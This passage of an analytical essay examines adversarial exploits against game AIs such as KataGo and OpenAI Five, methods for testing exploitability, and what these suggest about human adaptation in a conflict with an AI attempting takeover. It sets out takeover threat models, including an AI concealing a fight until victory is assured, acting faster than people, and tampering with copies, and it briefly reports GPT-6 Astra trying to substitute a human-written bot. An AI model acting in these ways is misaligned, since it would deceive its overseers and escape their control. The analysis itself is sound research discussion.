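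The arms race is better evidence that updates help. The "atari" and "stalling" attackers hadn't taken part in the earlier rounds. Both usually won when KataGo used 512 visits, but they stopped improving and almost never won at 4,096, where the original attacker had easily beaten the unrepaired network. Only the attacker that had trained through all nine rounds could often beat the final version at high search. Frequent updates may therefore protect a program better against new opponents than against those that have trained against every version. Two attackers are too few to be sure, though, because training can get stuck on a mediocre strategy.

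The repairs didn't teach KataGo a general defense against rings, because it kept losing to new variants after training on many others. The variants differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but a person who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop them all. This is evidence against the idea that training against hostile opponents also protects a program from attacks it hasn't trained on. However, the attackers in the arms race were all developed from one another, so they were not very varied.

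Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, especially if researchers can find new attacks more efficiently or make programs generalize better from each one. They also suggest updating a program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Their experiments don't properly test this second idea, because most of the attackers trained against fixed networks, and the KataGo updates in late 2023 weren't responses to the attacker training against them.

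### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's training continues, and in mid-2026 volunteers were contributing about 133,000 games a week, according to KataGo. If a few tenths of a percent of these still start from problem positions, the network gets several hundred such games a week.

In 2025 KataGo's developers were still correcting blind spots. They warned that FD3, a network some competitive users had tuned privately, might be slightly stronger than the official networks in normal games but lack some of these corrections. The strongest network in ordinary play may therefore not be the hardest to exploit. KataGo's ratings can't show which network is hardest to exploit, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which may share the same weaknesses.

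KataGo also released transformer networks in 2026. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses these networks, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable to circular groups, so the new design is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the positions that still give Go programs trouble. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an attacker against the 2026 networks, so it's unclear how much harder they are to exploit than the May 2024 version.

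## How to test whether dominance lasts

KataGo's Elo ratings leave out games against people, so they would stay the same even if thousands of people learned to beat it. Match scores and records from public servers can also fail to show a weakness, because most opponents have never studied the program. To find out whether dominance will last, researchers have to search deliberately for counter-strategies and record how hard they searched.

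### What an unbeaten record rules out

Suppose a program loses each game with probability p, and the games are independent. The chance that it loses none of n games is (1 − p)^n. The highest loss rate that still gives an unbeaten run a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were calling operations safe after a short series without a disaster. The rule works well even for small n. With 20 games, it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with the exact 14%.

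A run of 1,000 straight wins puts a program's loss rate below about 0.3%, but only against opponents like the ones it played. If one player in a thousand knows an exploit that always works, a program that plays 1,000 randomly chosen people once each has a 37% chance of not meeting anyone who knows it.

Repeated games against one person aren't independent either, because a player who finds an exploit will keep using it, while one who hasn't may lose a hundred games in the same way. The number of people who tried is therefore often better evidence of lasting dominance than the number of games. If 20 well-prepared experts all fail to find a counter-strategy, up to 14% of similar experts might still find one in the same amount of time. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 experts, and some games don't have that many.

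### Telling luck from a method

When a program loses, the score alone doesn't show whether the winner could win again. OpenAI Five lost 42 of its public games, including ten in a row to one team, which clearly had a method. Most of the other winning teams beat it only once. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams took part, so the average team played just 2.3 games. According to GamesBeat, players spent two and a half hours against the program on average, although one spent nearly 30.

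A simple check is to have the winner play ten more games using the same plan. A team that normally wins 1% of its games has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of winning three or more of the ten, but a 95% chance if the plan works half the time. Stronger players would need to play more games, because someone who wins 10% of games by ordinary play will win at least three of ten about 7% of the time.

### Conditions to record

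*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) argues that no contest between a person and a program can be completely fair, because the two differ too much in speed, senses and preparation. The paper is about contests meant to show whether a program has human-level intelligence. A search for counter-strategies doesn't need that kind of fairness, because future opponents will use whatever help they can get. The people in the test should therefore have plenty of help, and researchers should report what they had.

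Earlier tests differed a great deal in this respect:

| Program and opponents | Practice | Knew it was an AI | Help with studying it | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash on Gravon | 50 games among all opponents | no | none | yes |
| OpenAI Five in public | 2.3 games per team on average | yes | tips shared online | yes |
| Ataraxos against Niemeijer | 20 games | yes | time to prepare between games | yes |
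| Libratus against four specialists | 30,000 hands each | yes | teammates and nightly analysis | no |
| Generals.io agent against Mithraaaa | 249 games in two months | yes | recordings of every game | yes |

People play as they usually do when the program's identity is hidden. Hiding it therefore makes sense for measuring average strength, but makes the results nearly worthless as evidence of how the program would do against opponents who have adapted to it.

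Recordings let people study a program without using up their own games against it. Garry Kasparov complained that he should have had Deep Blue's earlier games before the 1997 match. As Canaan and colleagues point out, IBM had prepared most thoroughly for the openings it expected in games against him, although none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the match. A copy of the program is more useful than recordings because its owner can test an idea hundreds of times in private. Computer help can matter even more, as it did when Kellin Pelrine learned to beat KataGo.

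People also need a reason to look for weaknesses. Pim Niemeijer and Libratus's opponents played for money, while the Generals.io players had no prize. Instructions can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes an event where players tried any means possible to beat an early one-on-one bot that one professional, Sumail, had called unbeatable. In more than 1,000 games, the players found three types of exploit. One was luring the computer-controlled soldiers into a chase until dozens were following, which few people would try in a normal match.

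Finally, researchers should say which version of the AI people played. Over ten months, OpenAI changed OpenAI Five's network or training setup about once every two weeks. It moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the world champions. A weakness a team found in one version might have been gone by the next, so combining results from several versions can hide both what the players learned and what the developers fixed.

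### Two testers and twelve hours

DeepMind's work on Capture the Flag included a test of whether people could adapt. In the game, two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. Each game lasts five minutes, and the agents trained on a new randomly generated map for each game.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) first tested its agents in a tournament with 40 people who had played similar games. Each person played seven games with and against a mixture of people and agents, without knowing which were which or being able to talk to teammates. On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. The tournament measured average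 strength and gave people little chance to learn.

The researchers then asked two professional games testers, who could communicate freely, to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. Even after 12 hours of practice, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3% when each game used a new map.

The human players did far better on one complicated map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the humans could win consistently. They had played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drawn those routes on maps, and coordinated their flag captures to avoid them. IEEE Spectrum noted that this result appeared only in a supplement to the published paper. Someone who read only the main text would have concluded that the agents held up well.

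The testers' knowledge of routes helped only while the map stayed the same. Chess and Go are like the fixed map in this respect, since their boards never change. A game that changes its terrain may therefore protect an AI without making it play any better. But the fixed map was also unusually complicated, which could have made the agents play worse there. Letting the testers practice on a simple fixed map as well would have separated the effect of keeping the map the same from the effect of its complexity.

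The 25% figure is also hard to interpret without the number of games. Four wins and one draw in 16 games would give the reported percentages, and so would 32 wins and eight draws in 128. The testers' true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52% with 16 games, and from 18% to 33% with 128. The overall figure also doesn't show whether they were improving. A pair who won 5% of their early games and 45% of their late ones could average the same 25% as a pair who never improved, but they would be close to beating the agents regularly.

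The agents' faster reactions and better aim also make the result harder to interpret. They reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level without retraining them, the agents still won more often than people did. A similar handicap in the adaptation test would have shown whether the testers had good plans but were too slow to carry them out.

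### Training a program to find the exploit

Two testers can try only a few hundred games, but a program can play millions. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, proposed a general method for this, two years before the ring attack on KataGo. It trains an approximate best response to a frozen program:

1. Freeze the program. Its replies are now just part of the environment, so the exploiter can learn as it would in a one-player game.
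2. Have the exploiter search before each move, using the frozen program's own policy to predict its replies. If the game has hidden cards, the exploiter samples them with the probabilities implied by the program's play so far.
3. After each game, train the exploiter's network to predict the result and the moves that its search preferred.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then measure how much the exploiter wins.

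Let x be the frozen program's strategy, y the exploiter's, and v the value of the game. A perfect opponent would do at least as well as the exploiter, so

exploitability of x ≥ v − u(x, y)

The exploiter's winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. High winnings prove that the program has a weakness, but if they are low, the program may still have one that the exploiter failed to find.

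Timbers and colleagues compared this method with local best response, the poker test that looks only one action ahead. They used a simplified form of two-player no-limit hold'em and three opponents simple enough that the exact answer was known. The figures are in big blinds per hand, summed over both seats.

| Opponent | Perfect exploiter | Local best response | Trained exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
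| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Each method missed about a third of the possible winnings against one of the opponents. Local best response assumes that the opponent will call from then on, which is exactly right for the second opponent but badly wrong for the third. The better of the two results is at least 98% of the true figure in every row, which is a good reason to use several kinds of exploiter. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this in games with many agents. It produces three exploiters by different methods, gives each 50,000 practice runs, and reports the best result as a lower bound.

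An attack can fail even when a program is beatable, as a chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows. They trained their own, much weaker version of AlphaZero and attacked copies saved at different stages. The attacker learned to beat a copy saved after 50,000 rounds of training, but not one saved after 100,000 or more. The program was still far from unbeatable, because even with search it could not beat Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a first game, so it had no successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues later avoided this problem with KataGo by starting their attacker against early, weak versions.

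In Go, the exploiter won at every search setting tested, although it took longer to learn when the program searched more. It exploited computer scoring by playing until the board was almost full, after which both sides passed. The passing attack on KataGo later worked in a similar way. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. An automated test can find a real weakness under the rules it uses, but a person still has to decide whether those are the rules that matter.

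Exploitability is also a poor measure of how hard a weakness is to find. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) took a similar approach with Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training separate exploiters for each seat against copies of Solly from different stages of its training. The exploiters won about 1 point per round against an early copy and less against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the chess result shows that an exploiter can also do worse because its own training has stalled.

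In small games, researchers can compute an exact best response. This takes 30 microseconds in Leduc hold'em, while the trained exploiter took 150 seconds and was less accurate. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes exact exploitability for this reason, and warns that brittle programs can score well against fixed opponents. For Go or full no-limit hold'em, a trained exploiter is the practical choice. The attacks by Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day.

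### A combined protocol

A good test would use both people and exploiters, since each can find things the other misses.

Ten experts could each play 100 games against the frozen program. They would know what it was, have recordings of all its games, and earn money for each win. The researchers would plot each expert's win rate in blocks of 20 games instead of publishing only an average. If one expert went from winning 10% of games to winning 90% while the others stayed at 10%, the average would rise by just 8 points, even though that expert had found a strategy that reliably beats the program. The experts should also play some games against a second program of similar strength. If they improve equally against both, they have probably just become better at the game. If none of the ten finds a counter-strategy, up to 26% of similar experts might still find one within 100 games.

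Researchers can train an exploiter to beat the program, and they should state its budget in advance as a share of the computation used to train the program. Against KataGo, a budget of 1% would have been enough for the early passing attack, which took 0.13%, but not for the ring attack, which took 14%. Researchers should also try the same method on a program with a known weakness. If the exploiter can't beat that program, its failure against the new one means little. The best of several exploiters may owe part of its score to luck, so researchers should measure its win rate again in new games, with the program being tested searching as much as it would in a real match.

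If an exploiter wins, the next step is to see whether experts who study its games can win the same way without a computer. Pelrine could do this with the ring attack, but he couldn't make the gift attack work against KataGo with even moderate search. An exploit that only a computer can carry out is still dangerous wherever opponents are allowed to use computers. Researchers should therefore report results separately for people playing unaided, people who have studied an exploiter, and the exploiter itself.

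Once the developers have fixed the weakness, researchers should test the new version against both the old exploiter and a new one with the same budget. Testing against only the old one would be misleading. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, KataGo's repaired networks defended well against the original ring attacker, but a newly trained one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The researchers should also check whether the repair weakened ordinary play. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing too early, the patched KataGo won 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits, a loss of at most about 27 Elo points. If each repair weakens ordinary play this little and each new exploiter needs a much larger budget than the last, the program is becoming harder to beat.

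## What the game record can show about AI in real conflicts

KataGo plays Go far better than Kellin Pelrine, but Pelrine learned to beat it. Dota 2 players needed only three days to find a plan that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. These cases suggest an argument about conflicts outside games, which is that an AI with superior strategic skill might not keep power over people for long, because people adapt. The argument depends on four conditions:

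1. People survive their early defeats.
2. They can observe how the AI behaves.
3. They can try again.
4. The AI adapts more slowly than they do.

The AI must also have a weakness that people can find and use. Cepheus has almost none, so practicing against it is pointless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and they titled the chapter on conflict with such an AI "We'd Lose". The book's *Resources for Chapter 6* describes trying to counter or keep up with such an AI as dicey. According to Lawfare, the book doesn't settle whether an AI that turned against humanity would succeed.

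### Success provokes a reaction

In *Strategy*, a talk on his book of the same name, the military strategist Edward Luttwak (2002) explains why a winning method might stop working. A company with a good product can usually do better by selling more of it, but an army that keeps repeating a winning method will eventually pass what he calls the culminating point of success and collapse, because its victories provoke reactions. Neutral countries start to worry that they are next, and defeated enemies find allies. Luttwak thinks Napoleon and Hitler both made this mistake. A weapon can also be too successful. If no countermeasure could stop an anti-tank weapon, armies would give up tanks and the weapon would have no targets. Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace*, a review of the book, says a new technology gives only a brief advantage before opponents counter it, and then others counter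 the countermeasures.

Chess went through a similar cycle. Players countered early engines by locking the pawns together, and programmers responded with deeper search and better evaluation. But the cycle seems to have ended with the engines ahead. Luttwak assumes that opponents can always find another countermeasure, but no countermeasure can exploit an exact equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game.

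Two-player games also leave out much of what Luttwak describes, because they have no neutral countries that could join the losing side. Poker can have six players, but its rules forbid them to team up. An AI that beats every opponent separately might still lose to a coalition, and most of the games on record don't test this.

Luttwak's account also supports an objection to the argument from games. He says surprise works because the enemy isn't reacting, so the attacker briefly escapes the usual difficulties of war. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes a passage from the book that says attacks on an enemy's weak points require some combination of surprise and speed, since an enemy with time to react can protect those points. An AI that acted without warning, or much faster than people could respond, would give them less chance to adapt.

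### How much a better strategist gains

In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to surpass people in many fields but doubt that it would have a large advantage in long-term strategy. They argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead anyone tries to predict a complicated situation, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

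If errors in a forecast double every three days, they grow about 1,000-fold in 30 days. Making the initial measurements 1,000 times as accurate would therefore extend useful prediction by only about 30 days.

However, predicting 30 days ahead could be decisive against an opponent who can't see that far. One side can still predict better than the other, even though there is a limit on how well anyone can predict.

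Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above average but earned only a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1%. This is fairly weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for their experience and abilities the test doesn't measure. We also can't infer much from Swedish executives' scores about a system that could read every document in a company.

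Their stronger point is that people would have AI tools too. They think the relevant contest is between people assisted by AI tools that have short-term goals and an AI that makes its own long-term plans. Pelrine's wins are consistent with this view, because he learned the attack from a program that researchers had trained to beat KataGo.

Chess is less encouraging. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. If leaders came to approve whatever their AI advisers recommended, the outcome of a conflict would depend mainly on which side had the better AI.

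### Starting with an extra queen

People might also win by having more resources. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), tested this against Stockfish 14. The Elo formula gave titotal, rated about 1100, a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, titotal won about half, but needed about 50 attempts to beat it when it was missing only a rook. The blogger concludes that people might defeat a more intelligent AI if they discovered it early, while they still had far more resources.

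*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly argues that a grandmaster should easily beat AlphaZero if it played without its queen, estimating that its rating would be about 1500.

These conclusions depend heavily on which engine is playing. In the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, readers pointed out that Stockfish chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies, so it does little to set traps. It also wasn't designed to play without a queen, whereas Leela's handicap bots are built for such games. The discussion quotes Larry Kaufman's March 2025 estimate that a player needs a Lichess blitz rating of about 2550 to break even with the queen-odds bot when each side has five minutes plus three seconds a move; titotal's blitz rating was 1200.

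Kaufman estimates the break-even point at an over-the-board rating between 2300 and 2400, at least 800 points above the figure for AlphaZero. Slower games would be easier for people. But even if the extra time were worth 600 points, which is Leela Chess Zero's estimate for games where the bot starts without a rook, titotal's rating would still be far too low.

A big advantage is also hard to turn into a win. In the slow games of November 2025, nobody beat the rook-odds bot with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90% to 92%, according to Leela Chess Zero. In the 2026 challenge where the bot gave up its queen for a knight, Leela Chess Zero reported that beating it took more than 70 moves on average and that players often failed to win endings while still about a piece ahead. So titotal is right that enough resources can make up for weaker strategy, but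 an AI that has practiced fighting from behind may need to be much further behind before it loses.

### Surviving, watching and trying again

Losing a game does the loser almost no harm. Teams that lost to OpenAI Five could simply play again. In a real conflict, an early defeat might be the last. Suppose people have probability q of finding a working counter-strategy in each round. If they don't find one, they lose, and with probability d the loss is final. Their chance of ever finding the counter-strategy is

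q / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d))

If people have a 1% chance of beating an AI on each attempt, they will eventually succeed as long as they can always try again. If each defeat has a 1% chance of being final, their chance of ever succeeding falls to about 50%. If that risk is 10%, their chance falls to about 9%.

A company that loses customers to a rival's AI, or stops a cyberattack too late, can usually recover and try something else. People might not be able to do that after an AI takeover. One reader of titotal argued that a superintelligent AI wouldn't let people discover the fight until its victory was guaranteed. People would then have nothing to observe and no early defeats to learn from.

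But the AI would have to judge correctly that its victory was guaranteed. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% when it was about to lose a ring of stones and the game. An AI with a similar blind spot might reveal itself too early, though we can't estimate from the Go games how likely that is.

The researchers who found KataGo's weakness could also run the program on any position they liked, which people in a conflict might not be able to do. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one reader compared this to having a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and consulting it millions of times. A company whose own AI turned against it might have a copy to test, unless the AI had changed since the copy was made or had tampered with it. A country facing another country's secret system probably wouldn't have one.

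People can learn to beat an AI by observing how it plays, even without a copy of it. Players found ways to beat OpenAI Five from its public games, and two testers learned to beat DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents on a fixed map by studying the agents' routes.

Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) argues that weaker players shouldn't expect to find and exploit a stronger player's weaknesses. In the story, an ordinary chess player insists that strong players merely have different strengths and weaknesses. Another character replies that if one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third as well. An International Master may have weaknesses that other masters could exploit, but that doesn't mean a club player can find them.

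This describes ordinary chess well. It also partly fits KataGo, since people needed a trained program to find its weakness. OpenAI Five is a better counterexample, because people found its weaknesses without training a program to do it. But a program can have weaknesses and stay dominant. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that Stockfish doesn't understand every position better than every human, yet its rating is more than 800 points above the human record.

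### Which side adapts faster

Most of the programs that people learned to beat were very slow to adapt. OpenAI Five, for example, didn't learn at all during its public event. Libratus, which repaired its strategy overnight, won its match. Updating doesn't always work, and *Beyond the Board* describes new attacks that beat repaired versions of KataGo. But people in a real conflict can't assume that the AI they face will stay the same.

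Barak and Edelman expected that training would fix most of an AI's abilities. They estimated that a worker reads about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. They equate this to five million years of reading, although their figures give 500,000. Either way, the AI would learn very little on the job compared with what it learned in training. They accept that it could still learn from information it receives in use.

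That exception matters more than it did in 2022. An AI agent can now read a record of its failures, work out a new plan and write software to carry it out, without any change to its parameters. GPT-6 Astra attempted a crude version of this when it tried to replace its struggling StarCraft bot with a human-written one. KataGo can't attempt anything similar during a game. The newsletter Philosophical Multicore warns more generally against plans that assume AI's current weaknesses will last.

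Speed could give an AI a larger advantage in real conflicts than in games. A reader in the LessWrong discussion notes that a fast chess program still has to wait for its opponent to move, while outside games a fast AI could act a thousand times before people responded once. People facing a continuous attack might also lack the time that OpenAI Five's opponents had between games to share ideas and plan.

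### Advantages that AI has only in games

Games also help AI in ways that real conflicts wouldn't. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling games "a very, very unusual thing" and points out that chess and Go players can see all the pieces. But programs have also beaten experts at poker and Stratego, where some information is hidden, so hidden information is less of an obstacle than this suggests. The larger differences between games and real conflicts are probably in the rules, the opportunities for practice and the scoring.

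The rules of a game stay the same from training to the match. A losing chess player can't cut off the engine's electricity, add a new piece or bring in allies. In a real conflict, people can do things the AI never encountered in training. The AI can also break rules that people expected it to follow, so the lack of fixed rules doesn't always help the human side, but it does make the AI's game record a less reliable guide to how it would perform.

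Practice is cheap in games, where a program can play itself millions of times. Barak and Edelman point out that a program can try a move in a game, see what happens, then return to the same position and try another, which is impossible in the real world. Long plans are especially hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps is

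(1 − p)^H

With p = 1%, this is 37% for 100 steps but only 0.004% for 1,000.

Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by starting with very short games, as they did for the Generals.io agent. Nobody can run millions of short real wars for practice, and simulated wars would contain their designers' mistakes about how people behave. But AI systems trained on human writing start with a lot of knowledge about conflict, so they may need much less practice than a program that starts from random moves.

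Games also have a clear score, which helps both sides learn, though luck slows learning in poker. Governments may have to wait years to find out whether a policy worked, and even then they may disagree about why. This would make it harder for an AI to improve and for people to adapt to it.

From the game record, we can infer only that an AI's success against unprepared opponents is poor evidence of how it would do once they had studied it. KataGo and OpenAI Five both beat almost everyone but lost repeatedly to people who had found the right plan. These losses show that people can sometimes overcome a superior strategist, but not that they always eventually will. Most of the programs stayed dominant on average, and the clearest human recoveries came when losing had few consequences and the AI didn't learn from its defeats. Whether people would get the chance to study an AI, and whether it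 would learn about them faster, depends on the conflict.
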